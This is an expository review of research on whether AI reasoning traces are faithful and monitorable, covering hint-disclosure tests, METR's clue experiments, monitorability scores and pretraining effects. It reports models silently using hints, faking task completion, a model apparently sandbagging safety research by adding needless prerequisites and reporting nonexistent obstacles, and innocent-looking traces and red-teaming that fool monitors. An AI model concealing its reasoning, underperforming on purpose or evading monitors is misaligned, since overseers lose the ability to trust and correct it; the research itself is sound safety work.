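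### When the trace does real work

The two versions of the model in the example earn the same reward because the admission doesn't affect the answer, but written working often does. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of problems without a trace and 90% with 1,000 tokens of working. The working adds 0.6 to the average reward, and a penalty of 0.0001 per token subtracts only 0.1, so training will strongly reinforce it. Outcome reward can therefore make a trace more informative when the model needs written working to succeed.

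Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how often this happens. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 40 kinds of reasoning task and rewarded only the outcome. Before and after training, they cut each trace off at successive points, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its original answer with that after the full trace. If the probability was the same at every cut, the trace had made no difference. They call the average change the causal importance of the reasoning.

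Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended close to zero, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign that the model's answer was fixed before it began writing the trace. They also tested whether another model could derive the answer from the trace, with and without the question. By this measure, traces became less self-sufficient on 17 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only where training improved accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

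Most of this fits the reward argument. On tasks where both measures ended low, training the model to answer without any reasoning gave similar or better accuracy, so the trace had contributed little for the reward to strengthen. On a geometry task, by contrast, training produced traces with concrete working, such as slopes and equations of lines, that led to the answer. On a task about rearranging matrices, accuracy improved while the traces shrank to vague plans.

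Tasks whose traces had more causal importance before training tended to have more afterwards, though the rank correlation was moderate (0.40, where 1 is a perfect match). For self-sufficiency, the correlation was 0.62. Outcome reward changed the model's earlier habits on some tasks but did not erase them.

Even when a model works out its answer in the trace, the trace can omit something that influenced the work, as in the earlier chemistry example. Training that makes the written working more useful would not necessarily lead the model to mention the answer key.

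Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, examined whether outcome training improves disclosure as a side effect. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with rewards for accuracy and format only. Separate copies practiced mathematics, code, science, instruction following or a mixture. Along the way, the researchers tested how well a monitor could detect the influence of hints and other pressures from the trace. Their score, which comes from Guan and colleagues, is:

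monitorability score = share of influenced cases the monitor catches × share of uninfluenced cases it clears

A monitor that catches 80% and correctly clears 75% scores 0.60. One that flags every trace scores 0, because it clears nothing.

Most of the improvement came early, and its size depended on the training data. In the first 300 steps, the score rose by up to 0.17 with instruction-following data, 0.11 with mathematics and 0.06 with science. Over the next 500 steps, it rose by another 0.03 with instruction-following data, did not change with science and fell by 0.04 with mathematics. The early figures use the best score in that period, so chance probably inflates them somewhat. Even so, the pattern matches the early rise and plateau that Chen and colleagues found in a much larger model.

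Instruction-following data also helped when it came after training on the other subjects. Following 600 steps on those subjects, another 600 steps of instruction following raised Qwen3-4B's best score from 0.54 to 0.64 and the smaller model's from 0.42 to 0.57. These tasks reward a model for obeying detailed constraints in the prompt. Hints are also part of the prompt, so a model that has learned to read the prompt carefully may mention them more often. If so, a reward on the answer alone can encourage disclosure, but only as a side effect of teaching careful reading.

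General ability did not explain the gains, because models improved at most tasks during training while the relation between performance and monitorability varied from strongly positive to negative. Training the smaller model on mathematics problems that were too hard for it produced an average score of 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easy problems. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the model solved too few of the hard problems to develop consistent ways of reasoning.

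Harder test questions also gave lower scores. This can still be consistent with the idea that difficult tasks force a model to reason openly, because a hint can make a difficult question easy. A model that cannot work out the answer can copy the one in the hint, and copying needs no written steps.

One of their results counts against the worry about length. The smaller model's average score was 0.29 when it could write up to 8,192 tokens during mathematics training, and 0.36 when it was capped at 4,096. A cap differs from a penalty on each token because it does not penalize length until the model reaches the limit. But the result shows that pressure to be brief does not always reduce disclosure. It may remove rambling before it removes anything a monitor needs.

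Xiong and colleagues also examined attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier text when it produces a token. When monitorability was higher, the trace and the answer both attended more to the prompt, and the answer attended less to the trace. The researchers warn that this could create a false sense of monitorability, in which the model takes its answer from the prompt and writes a trace that only looks faithful.

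They checked this by changing the conclusion at the end of a trace and seeing whether the answer changed with it. For Qwen3-4B, checkpoints that scored well on monitorability mostly did well on this test too. For the smaller model, the two measures agreed in mathematics but less consistently in other domains.

### Which traces were really shielded

Many of the low disclosure rates come from models whose traces may have been under optimization pressure. That pressure might have caused the low rates, in which case they would be little evidence of what happens without it. The problem is plainest in the experiment by Turpin and colleagues, which tested ordinary chatbots, whose reasoning was not separate from the answer.

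It is less clear whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace was shielded. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) says the company did not apply its standard character training to the trace, because it wanted the model to reason as freely as possible. Other rewards may still have covered the trace. DeepSeek-R1's trace was clearly not shielded, since it was subject to language and safety rewards.

Developers have also exposed traces to rewards by mistake. Redwood Research lists several cases at Anthropic, including a technical error that exposed traces in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. For Opus 4, the cause seems to have been unclear priorities about whether to avoid training on the trace. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* describes similar accidents, which the company discovered with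 a new automated system. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

| Model | What developers or researchers have documented | Value as evidence about shielded traces |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No character training on the trace; other rewards unclear | Uncertain |
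| DeepSeek-R1 | Language and safety rewards covered the trace | Weak |
| Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview | Some traces exposed to rewards | Weak to moderate, depending on the extent |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.1 to 5.4 Instant, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini | Accidental grading of traces in some training runs | Weak to moderate, depending on the extent |
| GPT-5.5 | Not affected by the accidental grading | Better, though spillover remains possible |
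| Qwen3-4B and R1-Distill-1.5B, as trained by Xiong and colleagues | Accuracy and format rewards only, after earlier training on example traces | Good for changes during the experiment, weak for the starting level |
| Qwen2.5-3B, as trained by Yu and colleagues | Outcome reward only, with no earlier training to write a separate trace | Good, but from a small model |

R1's 39% therefore should not be treated as the disclosure rate of a shielded trace. R1's safety reward might partly explain why it disclosed hints about unauthorized access only 19% of the time, since a trace that mentions using stolen information could look unsafe. This is speculative, and other evidence suggests the opposite. Young found that models disclosed such hints more often than any other type, and cites a study of logic puzzles in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

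Claude's 25% is ambiguous for another reason. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models write down much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, largely because Anthropic's training has in effect optimized their traces. Greenblatt does not think the accidents are the main cause. Claude does not distinguish sharply between its trace and its answer, and sometimes reasons in its answer, so rewards on answers can also affect the trace. If Greenblatt is right, Claude's silence about hints is partly the result of traces that were not fully shielded from optimization.

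Experiments that track a model through outcome training are more informative, because they show what the reward adds to the model's existing habits. Chen and colleagues found that disclosure rose at first and then levelled off, and that it barely rose when the model learned to cheat. Xiong and colleagues found that the gains depended on the data. Yu and colleagues found that traces became less important to the answer on nearly half of their tasks. Together, these results are good evidence that outcome reward does not reliably make a trace faithful.

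These experiments are weaker evidence about how a model would behave if its trace had never been under pressure. Most of the models had learned to write traces before the experiments began, and some of their failure to mention hints may date from then. A cleaner test would start from a base model, train it on outcomes alone and run hint tests throughout training. The model that DeepSeek trained before R1, with rewards only for accuracy and format, would suit this test, but neither Chen and colleagues nor Young tested it. If such a model mentioned nearly every hint it used, optimization pressure would become a much more likely explanation for the other models' omissions.

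## The case that monitors can do without full faithfulness

If a model copies an answer from its prompt without saying so, its trace is unfaithful, but a monitor may still detect that the answer did not come from the written reasoning. Some researchers therefore think that disclosure rates, such as Claude's 25%, are a poor guide to whether monitoring works. They prefer to measure how often a monitor catches the behavior it is meant to detect.

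### The trace as a tool

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) sets out this view in detail. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, recommends thinking of the trace more as a scratchpad that models use for memory and planning than as their account of how they think. Similarly, an auditor can learn from an accountant's scrap paper which sums the accountant did, even though the accountant did not write it to explain anything and it may not show why they chose one method over another.

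If the trace is a tool, it should be most informative when a model has to use it. METR expects this to hold for complex behavior, such as planning covert sabotage or deciding to fake good behavior during training. It does not expect this for simple behavior, such as flattering a user or letting a protected characteristic affect the review of a job application, and accepts that a monitor may find no sign of such behavior in the trace.

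An earlier online essay, *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, in circulation by October 2024, argues that researchers had concluded too much from the experiments available at the time. Those experiments mostly tested whether a model's answer depends on its trace alone, which is different from whether the trace reflects how the model reached the answer. A model might solve an easy problem in one forward pass and then write a trace that accurately describes how it did so, even though the answer does not depend on that trace. Conversely, the answer might depend entirely on the trace, but through a code hidden in the wording, which would make the visible argument misleading.

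The essay illustrates the problem with a person who has to name the language most people speak in Paris. A machine takes over the person's voice, makes them say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and gives back control just before they answer. If the person then says "French", they contradict a statement they didn't choose to make. Researchers who alter a model's trace and check whether the answer changes to match would count this honest answer as unfaithful.

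*The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* also compares reading the trace with methods for interpreting a network's activations. Those methods often produce lists of features that are hard to interpret, and they only approximate what the network does. When researchers disable one component, a later one sometimes compensates, which makes the results harder to read. Researchers use these methods despite their flaws, so the essay argues that it is odd to dismiss the trace, which is already in ordinary language, because it sometimes omits things or misleads.

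This is a good argument for reading traces but a weaker one for relying on them. A researcher studying a network can learn a lot from a method that works most of the time, but a monitor guarding against sabotage may have to catch a single rare case. The essay is also consistent with shielding, because it predicts that traces will become unfaithful when training discourages a model from revealing its reasoning.

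### Strict and relaxed faithfulness

METR distinguishes strict from relaxed faithfulness. The strict standard, which is close to the one in Anthropic's hint tests, requires a model to acknowledge a clue it used. A trace can also meet the relaxed standard by containing every major step of the reasoning, even if it doesn't acknowledge the clue.

METR's example is a hard math problem with a clue that reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", which equals 23. In each of the three traces below, the model first tries and fails to solve the problem itself.

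| What the model then writes | Strictly faithful? | Faithful in the relaxed sense? |
|---|---|---|
| It saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, which is 16. Later it wonders what 16 plus 7 is, and answers 23. | No. It hides where the numbers came from. | Yes. It shows the steps from the clue to the answer. |
| The image seems to indicate 23, so it will go with that. (The image is the clue.) | Yes. It acknowledges the clue, though not by that name. | Yes, for the same reason. |
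| Divine inspiration tells it that the answer is 23. | No. | No. It shows neither the clue nor the steps. |

The first trace contains a lie, but a monitor that knows the problem can see that multiplying 8 by 2 is irrelevant to solving it. That is enough to tell whether the model solved the problem honestly, but not where it got the numbers. METR concedes that the relaxed definition is "somewhat fuzzy", and much depends on which steps count as major. In the earlier chemistry example, the model wrote out every step of its calculation but let an answer key decide which approximation to use. Whether that trace meets the definition depends on whether the choice counts as a step.

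Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava also found that counting acknowledgments can be too strict a test of faithfulness. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), they showed that a hint can influence the written steps even if the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the traces that had failed for not mentioning the hint passed other measures of faithfulness. Low disclosure rates may therefore overstate how often the written reasoning plays no part in reaching the answer. But even reasoning that does play a part is of little help to a monitor looking for the hint if nothing in it points to the hint.

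### METR's experiment

METR first repeated Anthropic's hint test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Its results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched Anthropic's within the margin of error. A model can pick the hinted option on a multiple-choice question by luck, and METR then tried to remove this weakness. When METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 science questions twice without hints, the model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second. In a hint test, such a switch could look like silent use of the hint. Anthropic's later study corrected for random guessing, but the correction assumed that the model was equally likely to guess any option, and a model that has ruled out two of the four will guess right more often.

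METR collected 199 difficult mathematics problems whose answers are positive integers that are nearly impossible to guess. For each model, it used only the problems that the model got wrong in all ten attempts without a clue. If the model then solved one with a clue, the model had almost certainly used the clue.

The 131 clues varied widely in difficulty. Some contained the answer itself. In one, a record of a software change, the answer was 4,002 plus the number of characters in a line of Latin placeholder text. The line had 54 characters, so the answer was 4,056. Another was an email exchange about a donkey that eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and has 8 inches left. According to the emails, the answer was the pasta's original length plus 4, or 15.

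METR graded the clues by showing them to each model without the mathematics problem and telling it to answer immediately. METR called a clue trivial if the model put at least 99% probability on the right answer, and classed it as requiring a trace if the probability was 1% or less. The three clues that METR had copied from Anthropic were trivial for every model. A model could decode such a clue in a single forward pass, so it did not need to write anything about it. METR dropped any clue that a model decoded less than 95% of the time when allowed to reason.

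By the strict standard, the models did poorly even on complex clues. But by the relaxed standard, OpenAI's o3, acting as a judge, rated more than 97% of traces faithful whenever a model had at most a 70% chance of decoding the clue without reasoning. METR then read the traces in this range that o3 had marked as unfaithful. Among 21,272 runs with clues that required a trace, it found only three (about one in 7,000) in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. METR could not rule out that the model had solved the problem honestly in those three. METR read only the traces that o3 had flagged, so the count leaves out any failures that o3 missed.

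METR next tested whether a monitor could detect which runs had used a clue. It gave o3 the mathematics problem, the trace and the answer, but not the original prompt. For comparison, it included runs in which models had solved easier problems without a clue. On prompts that METR had not used to develop the monitor, o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that did not.

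The detector also caught about 99% of runs with trivial clues, where models often failed the strict standard. This is METR's best evidence that an unfaithful trace can still reveal what a model did. The detector probably succeeded because the problems were too hard for the model, so its trace contained no real solution, and a competent reader could see that the answer came from somewhere else. Detection would be harder on a task where the model could write a good argument for any answer, such as ranking job applicants.

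Even these rates could produce many false alarms. If one run in 1,000 used a clue, then in 100,000 runs the detector would catch about 99 of the 100 that did, but it would also flag about 3,800 that did not. Only about one alarm in 39 would be correct. METR acknowledges that its error rates may not be low enough for every real use.

### How the prompt affected the result

Models often ignored the clues and kept trying to solve the problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time. METR therefore wrote a "rather unnatural" prompt that pushed models to use the clues. It kept only clues that the Claude models used at least 95% of the time with this prompt, with a threshold of 60% to 70% for Qwen.

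A model told to use a clue has little reason to conceal that it did. METR also noticed that the harder it pushed a model toward some behavior, the more often the trace mentioned both the behavior and the instruction. The prompt may therefore have made the traces more informative than they would be if a model used a clue without being told to.

METR tried to address this by working with Gray Swan, an AI security company. Gray Swan's expert prompters spent 119 hours trying to make the traces less faithful or fool the detector while the models kept using the clues. They made traces less faithful on easy clues but not on hard ones, and they did not find a way around the detector. But their prompts made the traces look strange, which probably made detection easier, and METR did not try training a model to conceal its use of clues. METR concludes that its results show only that the models did not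 hide their reasoning by default, not that they were unable to.

The detector may also have benefited from the design of the comparison, because the model could not solve the problems in the runs with clues but could sometimes solve those in the runs without clues. In practice, a monitor would have to tell good behavior from bad on the same kinds of task. More generally, METR notes that to score a monitor, researchers need to know what a model actually did, but when they can find that out easily, they have less need for the trace.

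### What a necessary trace has to be necessary for

Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in 2025. As Bürger and colleagues summarize the argument, monitoring had previously failed on tasks that models could do without a trace, so the trace could be a post-hoc rationalization. Emmons and colleagues argued that a trace becomes monitorable when the model needs it to do the task. In their experiments on such tasks, monitorability was perfect or nearly perfect.

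METR, which worked in parallel on different models, found much the same. It points out that Google DeepMind prompted models to reason in their ordinary output, whereas METR studied the separate traces of reasoning models. This difference matters for shielding because developers train ordinary output to be informative, which could make the reasoning in it look more faithful than a shielded trace would be.

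Bürger and colleagues think that dividing tasks by whether they require a trace is too crude. In their example, a model diagnoses patients from symptoms, laboratory results and characteristics such as age. The model may be unable to reach a diagnosis without using its trace to convert the laboratory values into familiar units. But once it has converted them, it may take the patient's age into account in a single forward pass. The model then needs the trace to make the diagnosis but not to factor in age, whose influence the monitor is looking for.

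They propose a scale of increasingly demanding conditions:

- The model may not need the trace at all.
- It needs the trace to reach the answer.
- It needs the trace to process the particular thing that the monitor is looking for, though this may amount to a slight bias spread over many steps.
- It must spend a long unbroken series of forward passes mainly on that thing.

Bürger and colleagues believe that Emmons and colleagues very probably tested the last condition, and that this explains their near-perfect scores. METR's hard clues seem to fit it too, since the model had to spend many steps decoding the clue that the detector was looking for. The failures that Bürger and colleagues found, including the unmentioned influence of a patient's sex, occurred under weaker conditions. They expect traces to become monitorable under the last condition if the series of passes is long enough, but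 this is a hypothesis. It assumes that nobody has optimized the trace directly, that its text is legible, and that the model has little control over what it writes there.

Korbak and colleagues concede that a difficult task may force only the harmless part of the reasoning into the trace. METR suggests that developers can sometimes make the harmful part harder. For example, a model may be able to tell a lie without written reasoning, but if developers question two copies separately, the copies have to coordinate on the same lie.

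Using a clue only stands in for harmful intent, an analogy METR calls "rather strained". Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's account of a more realistic case, in which Astra added unnecessary prerequisites to safety tasks, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. In most of these sessions, the trace contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behavior as misalignment.

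OpenAI then built a coding test with matched tasks. Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when the prompt presented a task as safety research, and about 16% when it presented the task as capabilities work. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and thought a simpler explanation was that Astra judged the tasks dubious but avoided refusing openly. Even if he is right, the result shows a limit of METR's argument. Doing a task badly could slow safety research, but it requires much less planning than most forms of sabotage, so a model may not need to write anything about it.

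### Scoring monitorability directly

Guan and colleagues first published a large set of tests that judge traces by their usefulness in December 2025. Neither their definition of monitorability nor their score, which Xiong and colleagues also used, requires the trace to be faithful. A monitor that flips a coin gets 0.25 on this score.

They use three kinds of test. In an intervention test, they change the prompt, for example by adding a missing section to a patient's records, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the model's behavior. In a process test, they use problems with only a few known solutions and check whether the monitor can find one of them in the trace. For one physics problem, which gives the distance a muon travels and how long it lives, experts listed three ways to work out its speed. In an outcome test, they can infer from the result what the model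 did. If a programming task is impossible and the model's code passes the tests anyway, the model must have cheated.

To score intervention tests, Guan and colleagues compare answers with and without the hint, as Bürger and colleagues did with patient attributes. Suppose that a model picks a certain option 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with one. The smallest share of those choices that the hint could have caused is:

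minimum share = (0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85 = 0.71

In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model follows a hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses among four options. They give a monitor full marks for catching influenced cases if it flags at least 71% of the model's choices of the hinted answer, whichever ones they are. This avoids penalizing the monitor for missing cases that the hint may not have influenced, but it can also be lenient. The hint causes 94% of these choices, so a monitor could miss a quarter of the influenced cases and still get full marks.

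Monitors given only the trace did better than monitors given only the model's actions and final answers, and monitors given everything usually did best. Longer traces were generally easier to monitor. Of the models that Guan and colleagues compared, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the least monitorable traces. But all the monitors were OpenAI models, which may be better at reading traces from other OpenAI models.

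Monitorability also depends on model size. Guan and colleagues found that developers can often replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model is much easier to monitor and only slightly less capable, but it uses more computation in total. They call the lost capability a monitorability tax. The finding fits the idea that the trace is a tool, since a smaller network can do less in each forward pass and should have to write more down.

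Guan and colleagues also followed two of OpenAI's large reinforcement-learning runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. In both, monitorability rose early and then stayed roughly level, apart from a marked dip midway through the Codex Max run. It tended to rise and fall with the length of the traces. The early rise and plateau resemble what Anthropic found in its hint tests, and they suggest that outcome reward did not reduce monitorability much at that scale. Two runs are limited evidence, however, and Guan and colleagues still expect that length penalties could teach a model to leave out whatever it does not need for the answer.

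Monitoring also clearly failed in some of their tests. In one set of tasks, the model's tools did not work or essential information was missing, and the model misbehaved if it pretended to have finished. Some traces gave no sign of the lie. Guan and colleagues suggest that the model did not need to reason to tell it, which again fits the argument from necessity. Monitorability improved substantially in many of their tests when they asked models follow-up questions and let the monitor read the reasoning behind the replies.

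Other developers have begun to use the same score. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model of similar size, using 30 responses with each intervention and 30 without. The two models did equally well on process tests.

In 2025, Guan and colleagues were cautiously optimistic, writing that the trends they had seen gave no particular reason for worry. Newer models have made that optimism harder to maintain. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra is much harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. This gap remains when the two models write similar amounts, so asking Astra to reason for longer may not close it.

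The UK AI Security Institute reports in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than it expected. METR had already written in 2025 that models might eventually become capable enough not to benefit from a trace on the tasks that matter. METR's results are good evidence about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B. Researchers would have to grade the clues again to extend those results to a newer model, because a clue that required a trace in 2025 may now be trivial.

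### When the trace makes a monitor worse

In a security simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, giving a monitor the model's reasoning trace appears to have made the monitor much worse. This may be surprising even if the trace leaves things out, since the monitor would still have the record of the model's actions and could ignore an uninformative trace.

Exame reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, monitoring records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation, missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full trace.

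According to Exame, OpenAI's system card does not give the number of records or explain why the monitor did worse. The trace may have contained an innocent explanation for the actions that misled the monitor, or the monitor may have handled the much longer text badly. The institute has warned that models from the same family may have similar blind spots, which could also have contributed. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to use only OpenAI models to process the full traces, which the institute says made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

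Exame gives no figures for false alarms, so the trace may also have stopped the monitor from flagging innocent behavior. Fewer false alarms could hardly make up for the drop in violations caught. On the score that Guan and colleagues use, a monitor that catches 49% of violations can reach at most 0.49, even with no false alarms. A monitor that catches 81% reaches the same score even if it wrongly flags about 40% of innocent records.

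The result comes from one simulation with one pair of models, and it runs against what Guan and colleagues found across a broad set of tests. But it may not be unique. Two months earlier, *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) described research in which monitoring could fail when a model's reasoning was the main clue that something had gone wrong. Guan and colleagues had also seen a few cases during OpenAI's training runs in which text in a model's final response, apparently written to win over a reward model, fooled the monitors.

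These findings are a problem for the view of the trace as a tool, because a monitor that reads the trace may treat it as testimony anyway. Guan and colleagues suggest studying whether monitors that see different material make different mistakes, and perhaps combining them. A developer could give one monitor only the actions and another both the actions and the trace, then investigate whenever either one raises an alarm. In the institute's simulation, this would have missed at most 19% of the violations, but produced at least as many false alarms as either monitor alone.

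## Does pretraining teach unfaithful explanation?

A model can mislead a monitor with an innocent explanation only if it has learned how to write one, and human writing is an obvious place to learn. The inheritance argument is that a base model picks up people's habits of explanation along with their language, and that these habits are a poor guide to what produced an answer. Textbooks contain the finished proof but leave out the failed attempts. Essayists often defend conclusions they held before they began writing. Even sincere writers omit causes they never noticed.

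Turpin and colleagues made an early version of this argument for language models in the 2023 paper that reported their experiment with the position of correct options. They pointed out that people's explanations are often incomplete, can misstate how someone reached a decision, and may be meant more to persuade than to report. They also suspected that training on human preferences would discourage faithful explanation further. Pretraining and later training are therefore both possible causes of unfaithful explanation, and most evidence about finished models cannot separate their effects.

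### How people misreport their own reasons

The classic evidence about people comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which reviews experiments in which researchers knew what had influenced people's behavior and could compare it with what people reported. In one, people afraid of snakes looked at slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The sound sped up for slides announcing an electric shock but not for slides of snakes. These people later went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who knew the sounds meant nothing, but when asked, they didn't report being less afraid. In another experiment, people changed their minds after writing essays against their own opinions. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion.

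Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explaining a judgment may consider what would plausibly cause such a judgment and report that, without consulting any memory of how they made it. Their reports are therefore accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, and inaccurate otherwise.

The hint tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet only partly fit this pattern. People commonly cite an expert's opinion as a reason, and Claude often did too. But grading code that shows the right option is also a plausible reason for choosing it, so borrowed ideas about plausible causes can't explain why Claude didn't mention that hint.

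### Why predicting text does not correct the habit

Pretraining adjusts the network to reduce a quantity called the loss. For each token of text, it is:

loss = −log(probability the network gave to the token that came next)

Suppose a web page gives the sum 36 + 59 = 95, and its author explains that they added 6 and 9, wrote down the 5 and carried the 1. If a network gives the word "carried" a probability of 0.6, its loss on that word is about 0.5. If it favors a different explanation and gives "carried" a probability of only 0.01, its loss is about 4.6. The loss depends only on this probability, so pretraining teaches the network to predict the author's explanation whether or not the network adds numbers the same way.

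Pretraining therefore rewards explanations that sound like the ones people write. These explanations will also be accurate if the network happens to work the way people say they themselves do. Pretraining can even encourage the network to work that way, because in many worked solutions later lines follow from earlier ones, and a network that uses the earlier lines will predict the later ones better. The inheritance argument is a reason to expect some unfaithful explanations, but it can't be used to estimate how many.

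### What happened inside the network for 36 + 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the clearest example of a mismatch, which occurred when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The researchers looked for features, patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to recognizable concepts, and traced how they contributed to the answer.

Researchers found that the model computed 36 + 59 along two main paths in parallel. One estimated the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gave a total near 92. The other found the last digit, using a memorized fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these give 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92.

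Claude answered in one word, and described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1 only after the researchers asked how it got the answer. The explanation is partly right, since the network did combine the 6 and the 9 to get the final 5. But the 9 in 95 came from the estimate, which Claude left out.

Anthropic suggests that Claude may have learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations that people wrote, while it had to learn mental arithmetic directly, without that guidance. This is an example of the inheritance argument, and it is plausible. However, Claude 3.5 Haiku had finished all its training, so although its explanation did not match its computation, we can't tell whether it learned the schoolbook explanation in pretraining or in a later stage.

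Claude also explained itself only after answering, unlike a model that writes a reasoning trace. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people who think aloud during a task can report what they are attending to at that moment. People questioned afterwards about something they never attended to have to infer the answer, and Ericsson and Simon blamed such inferences for the inaccurate reports that other researchers had found. Claude was in a similar position, because it had written nothing about its method that it could look back at.

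A reasoning trace is more like thinking aloud than explaining an answer afterward, since the model writes it before the answer and can build on each line. Anthropic researchers found that such text sometimes matches the model's internal computation and sometimes appears not to. When Claude wrote out steps for a problem that required the square root of 0.64, they found features inside the network for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of it. They could have missed it, because their method captures only a fraction of the network's computation even on short prompts.

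The addition example therefore applies best to traces on tasks that the model can do without writing, because nothing there forces the written steps to match the real ones. Even on harder tasks, a trace can leave out an influence, such as the patient's age in the earlier diagnosis example, just as people thinking aloud report only what they attend to.

### Following one model through training

A better way to find out where concealment comes from is to test the same model at each stage of training. Arav Dhoot did this in 2026 with OLMo-3, an open model whose developer publishes checkpoints, or saved copies, from different stages. Dhoot compared four of them:

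- the base model
- the model after supervised fine-tuning
- the model after direct preference optimization, a form of preference training that learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model
- the final model, after reinforcement learning on results that software can check

Dhoot took 100 multiple-choice questions that the base model answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. A data tag before each question presented a wrong answer as the correct one. Each checkpoint answered every question 20 times, for 2,000 runs per checkpoint. Gemini 3 Flash then judged whether the traces that ended in the tag's wrong answer hid the tag's influence. Dhoot calls the share that did "concealment".

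| Checkpoint | How often it gave the planted answer | Concealment | Common patterns in the traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | About 10% of runs | Highest of the four | Long, repetitive text that ignores the tag (85% of concealing traces) |
| After fine-tuning | Nearly twice as often, the highest rate | 0.43, the lowest | Points out that the tag conflicts with its own answer, then gives in (49%) |
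| After preference training | Slightly less often | Above 0.5 | Reinterprets the question to fit the planted answer (63%), or silently alters the working (42%) |
| After reinforcement learning | Least often | About the same | Cites other details in the tags, such as a success rate, instead of the answer key (72%) |

Most of the base model's high concealment is an artifact of format, so it is weaker support for inheritance than it first appears. Of the concealing traces, 85% rambled, 6% were empty, and in 9% the model gave its answer first and then wrote reasoning for it. Only this last group resembles the human habit of defending a settled conclusion, and it accounts for fewer than 20 of the 2,000 runs.

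Even the rate at which the base model followed the hint may be inflated. The questions had up to ten options, and Dhoot counted any run that ended in the planted answer as following the hint. A model that is wrong 40% of the time, and spreads its mistakes evenly over nine wrong options, would choose the planted one in about 4% of runs without using the hint. In those runs, leaving the hint out of the trace would not be unfaithful.

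In Dhoot's results, OLMo-3 became most open when it learned to write orderly traces, and smooth, misleading arguments became common only after preference training. A smaller test on 60 GPQA questions showed a similar but noisier pattern. If the model had simply inherited the habit from pretraining, the base model should already write such arguments, and later training should leave the habit unchanged or gradually reduce it. Pretraining may still have supplied the skill, since preference training strengthens some of the things a model can already write, and a base model that has read many bad arguments can presumably produce them. But how often OLMo-3 used that skill seems to have depended mostly on later training.

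The gap between DeepSeek's R1 and V3 in how often they mention hints points the same way, because their shared pretraining cannot explain it. Barez and colleagues nevertheless see a sign that unfaithful explanation is hard to remove. They cite Tanneru and colleagues, who penalized inconsistent explanations during training and found that, on complex problems, the models often went back to plausible explanations that had not driven their answers. This could happen if the models had inherited the habit from pretraining, but also if training had only partly corrected a habit from any other source.

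The preferred and rejected responses in preference training included the reasoning, so this stage put direct pressure on the reasoning text. The rise in concealment afterward is therefore not evidence against shielding. If anything, supporters of shielding would expect it. The next stage is more relevant to shielded traces. In that stage, reinforcement learning rewarded checkable results, and concealment stayed about the same. This fits the earlier argument that outcome reward does not depend on disclosure.

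Dhoot studied one family of models with one simple kind of hint, and describes the work as a proof of concept. A different measure also gives a more favorable picture of the same family. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its next. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model then predicts the first one's judgment of a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without it. Their score is:

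gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

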